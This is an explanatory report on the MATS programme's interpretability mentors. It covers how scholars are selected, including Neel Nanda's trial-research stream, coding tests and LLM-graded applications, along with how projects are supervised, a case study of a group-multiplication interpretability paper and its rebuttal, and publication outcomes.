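| Andy Zou | Winter 2023–24 | Representation engineering in his own earlier work |
| Jessica Rumbelow | Winter 2023–24 | Finding out what a model has learned from its training data |
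| Jesse Hoogland | Winter 2023–24 | Developmental interpretability |
| Adrià Garriga-Alonso | Winter 2023–24 and Summer 2024 | Benchmarks for interpretability methods, planning in networks |
| Stephen Casper | Winter 2023–24 and Summer 2024 | Model internals in a broad sense |
| Jason Gross | Summer 2024 | Proofs about small networks |
| Nandi Schoots | Summer 2024 | The science of deep learning |

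Some of these topics are far from the circuit analysis that ARENA teaches. Representation engineering, which Zou, Hendrycks and their co-authors describe in a paper MATS lists under summer 2023, starts from patterns across many neurons and uses them to monitor or control concepts such as honesty. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms in a network during training. In work MATS lists under summer 2024, Gross and three scholars turned an explanation of a small network into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. This is a demanding test of the explanation, since a vague or wrong one yields no useful guarantee.

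Rumbelow's application question gives an idea of her interests. She asked what one can learn about a model's training from its outputs alone, and how the answer changes with access to gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. Garriga-Alonso's scholars built test networks with known circuits to check whether an interpretability method finds the right circuit. They also looked for plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

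Who counts as an interpretability mentor is partly a matter of taste. One of the mentors listed under interpretability for the summer of 2024 wrote that neither he nor Casper worked on interpretability in a narrow sense, and that Schoots's projects sounded closer to the science of deep learning. Hubinger is a borderline case for a different reason. He was the programme's first mentor, in alignment theory. But Nina Panickssery, whom MATS records as his scholar in the summer of 2023, led a paper on steering the language model Llama 2, and he and Turner were among her co-authors.

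The mentors came from different institutions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists several people from the table, including Nanda at Google DeepMind, Sharkey at Apollo Research, Casper at MIT, Rumbelow at Leap Laboratories, Garriga-Alonso at the research organisation FAR AI, and Schoots at two London universities.

MATS also trained some of its own mentors. Hoogland was a scholar in the winter of 2022–23 and a mentor a year later. Arthur Conmy, who joined Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, and Panickssery, who joined Anthropic, also returned as mentors. By MATS's own count, only 26 people had mentored for it before the winter of 2023–24. Money can't ease the shortage of mentors in the way that scholars can when they are able to supervise others within a year or two.

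### Large and small streams

Nanda's stream was close to a programme of its own, with an earlier deadline and its own training phase. In the winter of 2023–24, he admitted 30 people to the training phase and took 10 of them into the research phase. The trainees watched him do research live, read papers in groups and worked on exercises together. This teaching takes a mentor about as long for 30 people as for three, so it is only worthwhile in a large stream. Scholars in a large stream also have peers nearby who use the same methods and can answer questions when the mentor is busy. Nanda seems to have benefited too. The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* covers how mentoring nine people at once helped him.

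A small stream can be built around one scholar's idea. Sharkey asked applicants to MATS for a project proposal because he thought mentorship worked best when scholars were driven to pursue their project, and often that meant choosing it themselves. His examples ranged from audio models to the philosophical question of what a feature is, and he was open to other ideas. By default he met scholars for an hour a week and steered lightly. But he warned that projects in singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in which he claimed no expertise, would be "high risk" with him. A stream of two or three people may have nobody else with the expertise the mentor lacks.

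Small streams aren't always so open. Sharkey, who had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire by 2026, asks for projects at least informed by a few specific ideas (MATS, *Lee Sharkey*). One is parameter decomposition, which breaks up a network's weights instead of its activations. Garriga-Alonso offered a choice of projects, but most concerned how networks plan. A stream's size is therefore a poor guide to how much freedom it gives, and applicants can learn more from the mentor's own description.

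The large stream has also become a source of scholars for the smaller ones. In MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, written for the winter 2027 cohort, Conmy says he will interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda doesn't get to work with. He would probably pair those he takes with his other scholars. This lets a second mentor use evidence that the first spent weeks collecting, and it gives good researchers who just miss a place with Nanda another chance.

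## Selecting scholars by trial research

After MATS divided its places among mentors, each mentor chose who would fill them. In the winter of 2023–24, 429 people applied and 63 got in, an acceptance rate of 15%. Rocket and colleagues report that the rate ranged from 2.6% (one applicant in 38) for one mentor to 33% for another. The previous summer, one mentor found no applicant good enough and accepted nobody. Admission has since become much more competitive. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data that seems to be an internal working document, reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for the summer of 2026, an offer rate of about 5.5%.

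MATS wants its selection process to be difficult. It expects most of its impact to come from a few exceptional scholars, so it tries to tell the best applicants from the merely good ones and accepts that hard questions put off some promising people. Mentors have mostly relied on credentials, written answers, coding tests and samples of real research to assess applicants.

### Credentials, written answers and coding tests

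In 2023 MATS told applicants that its ideal candidate had done technical research at postgraduate level, knew about as much about the alignment field as someone who had finished an introductory course, and wanted a career in AI safety. It also encouraged people who didn't fit this description to apply. That winter, 38% of scholars had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college, while 28% had a PhD or were working on one.

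A research record seems to count most when it is close to the mentor's own work. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an application for summer 2024 in which mentors asked mainly about two projects, one on making models forget dangerous knowledge and one on evaluating autonomous AI. They showed much less interest in the applicant's software engineering or survey paper.

MATS built a similar preference into the central scoring it introduced for the summer of 2026. As MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains, language models graded the applications for experimental research, and MATS combined the grades as

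score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S,

where R stands for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. R counts in full if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they chose. MATS multiplies it by 0.85 if the experience is in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it is in a distant one, so an excellent physicist may lose 40% of the largest component. This makes sense if relevant experience predicts good work, but it is hard on people who are changing fields, and a fellowship for newcomers should want some of them.

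Written questions take less time to answer than a research task and can test knowledge that a CV doesn't show. In 2023, David Dalrymple, who works on provably safe AI, asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and chance. A good answer shows that the applicant knows the subject, but not that they can finish a project. Some mentors' questions were really tasks. In the summer of 2023, one mentor asked applicants to spend two to four hours writing a set of questions that chatbots would probably answer in a friendly but incorrect way, and another two to four hours recording themselves testing models on it.

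Coding tests measure one skill fairly precisely. For the winter of 2023–24, MATS hired the testing company CodeSignal to test general programming ability, though it could afford tests for only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants. Of the accepted scholars, 40% had the perfect score of 600, compared with 15% of applicants. If both percentages refer to people who took the test, a perfect scorer was about 2.7 times (0.40 / 0.15) as likely to be accepted as the average test-taker. But one mentor rejected two applicants with perfect or near-perfect scores, one of each, and later told MATS that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

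It is less clear that good coders make good scholars. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* looks at the three cohorts before the summer of 2026. The test predicted admission with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so a coin toss would give 0.5. Among those admitted, however, the correlations between test scores and mentors' later ratings were close to zero, at −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

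The analysis recommends that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight, but the data don't justify that much confidence. Scholars who got in with a poor coding score presumably had some other strength, which would also earn them good ratings. Coding could therefore matter a lot among applicants and still show no correlation with ratings among scholars. MATS still lists a three- to five-hour coding assessment for experimental research in winter 2027, after the initial written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test.

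### Nanda's trial, step by step

Nanda asks applicants for a sample of their research. In the winter of 2023–24 he told them to spend about 10 hours, and at most 16, working on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, and then show him their progress. The previous summer he had told applicants that he didn't expect them to solve the problem, know the field already or get impressive results. In August 2025 he said that in an ideal application, the applicant teaches him something new by identifying a hypothesis, gathering evidence for and against it, and writing it up clearly.

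For example, an applicant might suspect that a small language model tracks which character in a story is holding a key. They could train a linear probe to read this from the activations, then patch those activations and see whether the model's answer changes. A good application would also test a simpler explanation, such as that the probe only detects the most recently mentioned name. Ten hours may not be enough to settle the question, but the work should show whether the applicant thought of the simpler explanation.

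That winter's 30 trainees worked remotely from 20 November to 22 December. The first three weeks included live research sessions, lectures, brainstorming of open problems and a lot of pair programming. Reading groups covered the IOI circuit paper and papers on superposition and sparse autoencoders, and trainees also debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful.

Trainees spent the last two weeks on the research sprint, working in pairs on a project of their own. Nanda admitted 10 of the 30, mainly on the basis of the sprint. The successful pairs continued their sprint projects in Berkeley, so the trial also gave them a start on their research.

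During the two-week sprint, a first idea often fails, and the pair has to agree on whether to repair it or drop it. The application can't show how trainees handle this. But each pair produces one project, so the mentor can't easily tell who had the ideas, and a strong trainee with a poor partner may do worse than they would have alone.

The format has changed little since. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the summer 2026 call. The table compares it with the winter 2023–24 round and Nanda's August 2025 call. A dash marks a missing figure.

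| Research phase | Application task | Trainees | Places | Share of trainees admitted | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | about 10 hours, at most 16 | 30 | 10 | 33% | 10 weeks |
| January–March 2026 | about 12 hours, at most 20 | about 32 | about 8 | 25% | 12 weeks |
| June–August 2026 | — | about 32 | about 8 | 25% | 12 weeks |

The 2025 task took slightly longer, and applicants could spend up to two more hours on a summary of their findings. Nanda now calls the training phase the exploration phase, and describes its first three weeks as part-time and largely self-directed, with trainees choosing how to divide their time between reading, talks and projects of a few days. Trainees for the summer of 2026 were to hear in mid-March whether they had a place from June, whereas in 2023 the sprint ended only 17 days before the research phase began. The longer gap gave trainees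 with jobs more time to arrange leave or resign.

### Language models in applications

By August 2025, Nanda was strongly recommending that applicants use language models for code and writing. He wanted to know how well applicants would do as researchers, and researchers use these tools. He provided a file of papers, tutorials and library code, about 600,000 tokens long, for applicants to load into a model. Applicants remained responsible for the quality of the result, and he warned that he would reject documents that read like "LLM slop".

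MATS's general rule is nearly the opposite. Its *Frequently asked questions* bars applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular form or test allows it. MATS monitors for such use and may disqualify people for it. Someone who applies both to Nanda and to other mentors must therefore follow two different rules.

A ban preserves a test of what applicants can do alone, but it relies on detection, which can miss some who used a model and wrongly flag some who didn't. Nanda's policy is easier to apply fairly, and it suits a task meant to resemble real research. But as models improve, he can learn less about an applicant from a good write-up.

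### What selection costs applicants

Nanda asks every applicant for many hours of work before he turns anyone down. If N people apply for P places and each spends h hours, applicants spend N × h / P hours for each place filled, which equals h divided by the acceptance rate.

Nanda and MATS don't give the number of applicants to his stream, but the range of acceptance rates in winter 2023–24 allows a rough estimate. If the range includes his stream and counts final places, his 10 places imply between about 30 and 385 applicants. At 10 hours each, they spent between about 30 and 385 hours per place. Assuming 200 applicants, the figure is 200 hours. Under the August 2025 rules, with 12 hours each and eight places, 200 applicants would spend 300 hours per place. Only 32 would reach the exploration phase, so the other 168 would work 2,016 unpaid hours in total.

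The later stages take more time. In the winter of 2023–24 the stipend for the training phase was $4,800, or 160 hours at the usual $30 an hour. For 30 trainees, that comes to 480 hours for each of the 10 places, though much of this time was for teaching as well as selection. Rocket and colleagues say that 24 trainees received the stipend and 15 took part without one because funds were short. Those figures don't quite match their count of 30 trainees and 14 auditors, who attended knowing that they couldn't advance. Even so, at least six people competing for a place must have gone unpaid. Nanda's call of August 2025 promised a stipend in every phase.

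A process that starts with short tasks takes less of applicants' time. Suppose 2,200 people each spend three hours on a first application to MATS, and the 600 who advance each spend another five hours on tests. That is 9,600 hours, or 80 hours for each of 120 offers, before interviews and mentors' own tasks. But MATS then rejects most people without seeing them do any research. The ordinary route can also take an individual a long time, and *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* reports 31 hours of work on applications.

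The selection process favours applicants with free time. A student on holiday can find 12 hours for the application more easily than a parent with a full-time job can, and people with free months beforehand have a further advantage because general preparation doesn't count towards the limit. The two-week sprint is full-time, so most employees would have to take leave for a one-in-four chance of a place. Nanda acknowledges that people with jobs may struggle to make time for the exploration phase. He also warns that most of its events take place between 5 and 8 p.m. UK time, which is the middle of the night in Tokyo. He says the events aren't necessary, but someone who misses them loses much of the contact with him and with possible partners.

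Another drawback is stress, since trainees have to find partners among the people they are competing with. Nanda says they are generally kind and cooperative, but that some find the competition very stressful. MATS reports that applicants often see its hard selection problems as fun and useful practice. It bases this on conversations with past applicants and scholars, but people who gave up halfway through a task were probably less likely to be included.

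The trial gives people without credentials a way to show what they can do. Nanda lists the backgrounds of 33 scholars from his four most recent cohorts as of August 2025. The group included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, two quantitative traders and a former entrepreneur. Thirteen had postgraduate training in machine learning or were getting it, so a conventional background was common but not necessary. Nanda says five of his eight scholars in the summer of 2025 had done little or no mechanistic interpretability before. For applicants like these, 12 unpaid hours may well be better than a quick rejection based on a CV.

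### What happened to those who didn't get in

Most trainees don't get a place, so the programme's value depends largely on what they take away. Most of the figures on this come from Nanda himself. He reports that the median participant rated the exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. Of those who didn't get into his research phase in summer 2025, he says, five found other MATS mentors through taking part, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. If that round had about 32 trainees, the number he planned for the next one, about 24 missed a place with him. About a fifth of them would then have found other mentors and at least a third would have written papers with his help, though the two groups may overlap.

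This record is better than most job applications can offer, but Nanda was recruiting when he published it, and helping with a paper doesn't mean that the paper was published. On his MATS page, Conmy says he plans to interview people from the sprint, which gives this account some outside support. Nanda also invites people to try again, and MATS (2026) finds that returning applicants do better than first-time ones, mostly because more of them pass the early stages. It is unclear whether applicants improve between attempts or whether stronger applicants are more likely to reapply.

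The testimonials support this. Jay Bailey, who missed out on a place in the winter of 2022–23, wrote that the training had helped him understand whether he wanted to pursue mechanistic interpretability long term. Itamar Pres, a trainee in the summer of 2023, said almost a year later that it had made him more confident and more sceptical, and that he had followed the field closely since. MATS chose to publish these two statements, so they show that some people benefited but not how many. The 14 auditors are more persuasive evidence, since they gave their time to the training with no chance of a place. As far as MATS knows, though, none of them completed the sprint. The teaching apparently attracted people for its own sake, but two weeks of full-time work may be worthwhile only for someone who can win a place or get a paper out of it.

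There is almost no evidence about people who fail at the first stage. Nanda says he has sometimes heard from unsuccessful applicants who enjoyed the task so much that they decided to pursue research, but those who gave up because of the task had little reason to write to him.

### How a trial can choose the wrong people

Nanda calls his assessment of applicants "super noisy". MATS as a whole has the same problem. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses test scores, education and, in later cohorts, reviewers' grades to predict mentors' ratings of scholars. These explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts, each with fewer than 70 scholars. Some of the remaining variation must come from the mentor, the project and luck. The ratings are also imprecise, because mentors seem to form one overall impression of a scholar and give similar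 marks for everything.

Suppose a trial explains 25% of the variation in ability (a correlation of 0.5), and a mentor admits the top eight of 32 trainees. If scores and abilities are normally distributed, about four of those admitted will be among the eight ablest trainees. A lottery would find two on average, and a perfect test would find all eight. The trial is worth having, but missing about half of the best trainees is a problem for MATS's case for hard selection, which depends on picking out the very best. The same analysis describes fine ranking among the top fifth of applicants as "largely guesswork".

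A sample of research should be a better basis for selection than a score based on a CV, but there is little direct evidence that it is. In the summer of 2026, 23 of Nanda's trainees also went through MATS's central selection. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked eight of the 14 who failed the central screen, and five of the nine who passed, as people they would like to take. Mentors were therefore about as likely to want a trainee who failed as one who passed. The trial may reveal ability that the central score misses. But 23 people are too few to be sure, and some of the rankings may have come from Nanda's own stream, in which case they only show that he likes the people he selected.

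The trial may also reward familiarity with one mentor's methods. Someone who already knows TransformerLens can spend all 12 hours on the problem, while an equally able newcomer may spend three of them learning the software. Nanda accepts any application that shows strong research skill, but he admits he is more excited by those that match his interests, which change. MATS's *Neel Nanda* describes him as more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious mechanistic interpretability and more hopeful about practical uses. An applicant who prepared with his older papers could choose a problem that Nanda no longer finds exciting. Five of his eight scholars in 2025 were near-beginners, which suggests that familiarity isn't decisive, though a lack of it may still have kept out others who were just as good.

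A mentor may also mistake polished writing for good judgement. Nanda sees the research mainly through the write-up, and he tells applicants not to rush it because he values communication. Clear writing often reflects clear thinking, but it can also hide a weak experiment, and a language model can now produce it. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports on a test that asked applicants to evaluate a made-up research direction. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 who took it for misusing AI. Those 24 averaged 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 of the group that exceeded expectations and well above the 53.2 of the group that met them. So the score alone couldn't show whether an applicant had good judgement or had used a good model. Mentors ranked only three of the 24, but the flags may have helped them choose.

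Nanda's trial allows AI use, so there is no need to flag it. He needs to know which decisions the applicant made and why, and this may not be clear from a polished summary. The sprint gives him another chance to find out, because he can ask about decisions made over two weeks. But only applicants he has already let through reach the sprint, and someone with good judgement and a clumsy write-up may not be among them.

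## Supervising a project from first idea to paper

Selected scholars have 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research to turn an idea into results. Those in Nanda's stream bring a project from the research sprint, but many others still have to choose one. Few scholars finish a paper in that time, so much of the writing happens in the extension phase.

### Kinds of project and who chooses them

Most interpretability projects by newcomers take one of four forms. Some explain a single behaviour, as the IOI researchers did for GPT-2 Small. Others replicate a published result and extend it to a new case, which suits beginners because they can check their code against a known answer before trying anything new. A third kind tests a method, which requires cases where the right answer is known, such as the networks with known circuits that Garriga-Alonso's scholars built. The fourth kind produces a tool.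 Its worth depends on whether other researchers use it, which may not be clear until long after the programme.

Mentors differ a lot in how much say they give scholars. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues report that about a quarter of scholars had "total creative control" over their research direction. Another quarter picked from a list or took a project their mentor assigned, and the rest were in between. The next winter, mentors and scholars most often shaped an idea together.

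A ready-made project makes a publishable result more likely, but the scholar may learn less from it. One reader of the summer retrospective pointed out that a scholar could produce excellent work from a mentor's list without learning to form new ideas or choose between directions. But a scholar in the winter cohort said their mentor's advice on directions had saved them from far less valuable research. Shaping seems a reasonable compromise, since the scholar has to propose something and the mentor can still stop a bad idea early.

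Mentors also differ in how closely they follow the work. In the summer of 2023, about half of scholars said their mentor discussed only the high-level direction, and the other half said theirs also discussed implementation details. Mentors who spent more time with their scholars were no more likely to discuss details. After that summer, MATS asked each mentor to write a statement about their mentoring style so that applicants could avoid a bad match. The mentors from New York University, for example, promised an hour a week for each project, detailed comments on drafts, and Slack replies typically within 48 hours.

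### One project: *A Toy Model of Universality*

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) is a good project to follow because the three recorded who did what, and because other researchers later challenged its main claim. It began with a problem left unsolved by Nanda's earlier work. He had worked out how a small network adds numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again from 0 after 112. The same approach covered several related tasks, but not composing permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects.

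Nanda told The Inside View that he raised this puzzle at a party. Sam Marks and Joe Benton, who were there, suspected that the answer involved representation theory, and Marks later sent Nanda a first draft of an algorithm. Chughtai then took on the project as a MATS scholar. The acknowledgements place it in "SERI MATS 2.1". MATS later used numbers ending in .1 for extension phases, so he probably did much of the work in the extension of the summer 2022 programme.

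The question was whether networks trained on the same group operation learn the same algorithm. If they do, researchers can apply what they learn from one network to others. Otherwise, they may have to start again with each network, and automated methods become more important.

#### The proposed algorithm

Each network receives two elements of a group, a and b, and has to output their product ab. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

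1. Turn a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹)).

ρ is a representation, a rule that assigns a matrix to every group element so that multiplying matrices matches composing elements. The trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. It is largest for the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. When c = ab, abc⁻¹ is the identity, so the right answer gets the highest score.

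Adding hours on a clock is a simple case. The algorithm represents each hour k by a rotation through 30k degrees. To add 5 and 9, it combines rotations of 150 and 270 degrees into one of 420, which is the same as 60. A rotation through angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, so the score for answer c is 2 cos(60° − 30°c). This gives 2 for c = 2, about 1.73 for c = 3, and −2 for c = 8. The algorithm therefore outputs 2, the correct hour.

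Chughtai and his co-authors used the 120 permutations of five objects for their main experiment. The network they studied relied on two representations. The "sign" representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number, so it can only narrow the answer to half of the permutations. The "standard" representation uses four-by-four matrices and is enough to identify the answer by itself.

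#### Evidence from the weights and outputs

Chughtai and colleagues tested the algorithm on the network's outputs first. The logits had a correlation of 0.509 with the scores predicted from the sign representation and 0.767 with those from the standard one. These two sets of scores are uncorrelated with each other, so the shares of variance they explain can be added:

0.509² + 0.767² ≈ 0.85.

Two patterns accounted for about 85% of the variation in 120 logits. The researchers then examined the network's neurons and found 119 devoted to the standard representation, 7 to the sign representation, and 2 that never activated.

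Ablation gave further support. The network's loss, a measure of its error, was about 0.000002, compared with about 4.79 (ln 120) for guessing evenly among 120 answers. Removing the directions for ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the corresponding directions for the sign representation raised it only to 0.0009.

Chughtai automated parts of this analysis and applied it to seven groups and two network architectures. All the networks seemed to use a version of the algorithm, but often with different representations, even when only their random starting weights differed. Chughtai and his co-authors call this evidence for weak universality (shared general principles) and against strong universality (the same features and circuits).

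#### What the mentor contributed

Chughtai led the project, wrote the code, ran all the experiments, worked out what the networks did and wrote the paper. Chan helped with framing and editing. Nanda supervised throughout and supplied the puzzle and much of the theory. He turned Marks's draft into the complete algorithm and showed that a single representation is enough if it gives every group element a different matrix. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper in 2023, so Chughtai, a scholar from one of the first MATS cohorts, had a first-author paper at a leading conference.

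#### The rebuttal

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the set-up and came to a different explanation. Its authors also found that the weights concentrate on particular representations, but they found no evidence that the network multiplies the matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation. They argue that it uses cosets. For example, all the permutations that move object 1 to position 3 form a coset. Roughly, if b moves object 1 to position 3 and a moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5, then ab moves object 1 to position 5. Enough facts of this kind determine the whole permutation without any matrices.

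Much of the original evidence fits both explanations. The rebuttal includes a proof that, for the cosets these networks use, the number of shared cosets also correlates with the trace scores. A network that tracks cosets would therefore produce logits much like those Chughtai measured, and ablating the relevant weights would damage the network too. The finding that networks choose different representations probably still holds, since it doesn't depend on how they combine them.

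Nanda had acknowledged on The Inside View in 2023 that there was a fairly compelling rebuttal, which he hadn't yet read, and that the paper might have misunderstood the algorithm. Researchers are still working on the question. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) includes a result about functions that fit both descriptions, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) still analyses these networks in terms of representations.

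In the same interview, Nanda describes three ways of doing research: exploring a system he doesn't understand, looking for evidence that a hypothesis is right, and trying to disprove it. The universality project looked very thoroughly for evidence that its hypothesis was right, but an experienced mentor, a second senior co-author and the peer reviewers all missed a rival explanation that fitted much of the same data. A conference paper is good evidence that a scholar can complete a project, but weaker evidence that the result is right.

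### Hours with the mentor

In the winter of 2023–24, the median scholar reported 2.0 hours a week of communication with their mentor, and the average was 3.0 because some scholars got much more. Nanda told The Inside View that two hours a week per project was enough for great research. By August 2025 he was offering each pair of scholars 1.5 hours a week, plus some support on Slack. MATS's default may now be lower still, as *what i like about mats and research management* gives it as a weekly 30-minute meeting.

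The table shows what each arrangement would cost a mentor with eight scholars.

| Arrangement | Contact per week | Mentor's weekly total |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 average, scholars seen separately | 3.0 hours per scholar | 24 hours |
| Winter 2023–24 median, scholars seen separately | 2.0 hours per scholar | 16 hours |
| Nanda in 2023, assuming pairs | 2.0 hours per project | 8 hours |
| Nanda in 2025 | 1.5 hours per pair | 6 hours |
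| More recent MATS default | 0.5 hours per scholar | 4 hours |

The first two totals are probably too high for most mentors. Several scholars may have counted the same group meeting, and their answers may include written messages, which Nanda's 1.5 hours leave out. Even so, pairing saves time. Nanda spends 4 × 1.5 = 6 hours a week meeting eight scholars in four pairs, and each scholar gets 1.5 hours with him. Meeting each of them separately for 1.5 hours would take 12 hours.

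Nanda thinks so little time can be enough because research taste is slow to acquire but very quick to use. He describes himself as fairly hands-off, and former scholars have told him that he expects independence and can be blunt. His format therefore relies on scholars who can work for most of a week without help. Scholars also learn from each other. In *Copy Suppression and SERI MATS 2023*, a co-author of a summer 2023 paper writes that two of his co-authors "hard carried" it.

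### From optional coaching to research managers

A mentor with an hour or two a week has little time to help a scholar who can't decide what to do next or has fallen out with a collaborator. In the winter of 2022–23, MATS introduced Scholar Support, a voluntary coaching service for such problems. Coaches didn't share what they heard with mentors or other evaluators. Mentors help decide who may continue in the programme, so scholars have a reason to hide difficulties from them.

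By the summer of 2023 there were five coaches. Of the 60 scholars, 49 met with a coach at least once, but ten accounted for half of the coaching hours. Because coaching was confidential, mentors didn't learn about problems they could have solved. If two scholars with the same mentor saw different coaches, nobody would notice that they had the same problem.

That autumn, MATS tried a different arrangement with Ethan Perez, one of its mentors. A staff member held a compulsory weekly meeting with each of his scholars to ask about progress, main obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, then summarised the answers for him. Perez said these notes added "almost all of the value" of his own individual check-ins, and MATS made research management the standard form of support for the following winter.

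In *About my Job*, a MATS research manager describes weekly meetings of about 30 minutes with each scholar, plus about an hour of follow-up that includes commenting on drafts. In the meetings, they discuss results, plan experiments, set goals for the week and work out what to ask the mentor. The job can also involve joining the research team in a supporting role, according to MATS's *Research Manager*. Managers also help with more basic problems. One helped a scholar set up cloud computing, and another scholar realised while talking to his manager that he was almost constantly short of sleep.

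Rocket and colleagues asked scholars and mentors how large a grant they would have valued as much as the winter's research management. The table compares their answers with scholars' answers about Scholar Support the summer before. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | Scholar Support, scholars | Research management, scholars | Research management, mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent grant, median | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
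| Equivalent grant, average | $3,705 | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Productive hours gained, median | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Productive hours gained, average | 22 | 21 | 8.9 |
| Likelihood of recommending it, out of 10 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.7 |

Scholars seem to have valued coaching and research management about equally. The summer average is much higher mainly because a few people gave very large figures, including one of $40,000. The comparison also favours coaching, the older service, a little, because only people who had chosen it rated it, whereas 92% of winter respondents had met a research manager.

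The change mainly helped mentors, whom the coaches had not served directly. One mentor learned about small problems from the research manager and dealt with them at the next meeting. He thought he would otherwise have noticed them much later or never. Another switched from group to individual meetings after scholars asked for this through their manager. Most mentors (57%) said they would "probably not" have spent the extra time on their scholars themselves. Only 7% of scholars thought their mentor would probably or certainly have given them better support than their research manager did.

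These answers add up to about $96,000 for scholars and $88,000 for mentors. They are guesses about a hypothetical grant, and judging whether the service was good value would also require subtracting the staff's salaries. Of the mentors with a research manager, 40% suggested that the manager could have more research experience. The new system also gives up some of the privacy that had been a reason for coaching. MATS planned to pass information on with scholars' consent, but a scholar who hopes for a mentor's endorsement may still be careful about what they tell someone who reports to that mentor. MATS kept a separate community manager for personal problems and conflicts.

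### The research plan and the final talk

Halfway through the research phase, every scholar hands in a research plan. The plan describes a way AI could cause serious harm, how the research could help prevent it, and what the scholar will do and produce. In the winter of 2023–24, ten MATS alumni graded the plans, giving up to 20 points for the first part and 40 for each of the others. The median total was 76 out of 100.

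The plan is also a draft grant application. That winter, 42 scholars applied for money to continue their work from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers, and 30 received it. At the start of the programme, 69% of scholars felt unconfident about writing a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. But writing the plan takes time away from research. In the summer of 2023, some mentors told their scholars to give it low priority, and some scholars who already had funding neglected it.

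The research phase ends with a symposium, where each scholar gives a ten-minute talk to other scholars and researchers from the area. The audience awards up to 50 points for what the scholar did, 30 for why it matters and 20 for style. The average score in both 2023 cohorts was 86 out of 100. Many graders were friends and colleagues of the speakers, so the talk is probably more useful as a deadline and a source of questions than as a measure of quality.

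### Finishing in the extension phase

Ten weeks is often long enough to find a promising result but too short to check it and write it up. Almost all the scholars who continued after the winter of 2023–24 did so because they had just built momentum and were still far from a publication. MATS chose them based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they had outside funding.

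| Cohort | Scholars in research phase | Applied to continue | Accepted | Accepted as share of cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 33 | 25 | 42% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 50 | 36 | 57% |

The 2024 extension ran from April to July. The deadline for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, came seven weeks after the extension began, so scholars who wanted to submit had to decide quickly which results were strong enough. Mentors were less involved than before, and scholars found research managers more useful than in the main programme. Some scholars enjoyed the freedom, while others felt isolated. In one case, new scholars were extending earlier MATS research without knowing the person who had done it, and an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

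About 75% of the extension scholars published their work in some form, such as a conference paper, a blog post or code. MATS gives two versions of the share who got into a conference or published a peer-reviewed paper, either 57% of the whole group or 57% of those who had published something, which is about 43% of the group (0.75 × 0.57). For 36 scholars, that is about 21 or about 15 people. Both figures are uncertain because only 18 scholars took part in the follow-up about five months after the extension, and those with a paper may have been more willing to answer.

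Mentors had expected somewhat more publications. Halfway through the research phase, they judged that 43 of 56 scholars (77%) could have a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to. The two groups differ, but the lower publication rate among scholars who had four extra months suggests that many projects were harder to finish than they looked, or that the scholars chose different goals.

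Nanda reported a higher rate for his own stream in August 2025, when he said that almost all his recent scholars had published a paper at a top conference as joint first author. He was recruiting at the time, but he also selects people by watching them do research and organises the research phase around writing a paper. He mentions extensions of 3 to 12 months, which give more recent scholars longer to finish.

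### How projects go wrong

Changing topic sets a project back far more in the eighth week than in the second. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75% of scholars named their publication record as a career obstacle, a higher share than at the start. The following winter, the share fell during the programme but was still over 60% at the end. Rocket and colleagues suggest that the winter scholars had concentrated on publishable projects instead of changing direction repeatedly or doing work they couldn't publish.

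A research manager can often predict a late change of direction. The scholar may bring a new main question to each weekly meeting, or hand in a research plan for a project they haven't started. But some changes are deliberate. MATS staff said in the comments on the summer retrospective that some mentors encourage scholars to change direction often and care less about output, because this develops research taste. Scholars working with these mentors should know that they may leave without a paper.

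A scholar who never changes topic can still produce unpublishable work. One warning sign in interpretability is a growing collection of graphs with no claim that an experiment could prove wrong. Another is a result seen in only one network or on a few prompts. A mentor can catch both by asking early what the paper's main claim would be. Scholars must also state in the research plan, by the middle of the programme, what they intend to produce.

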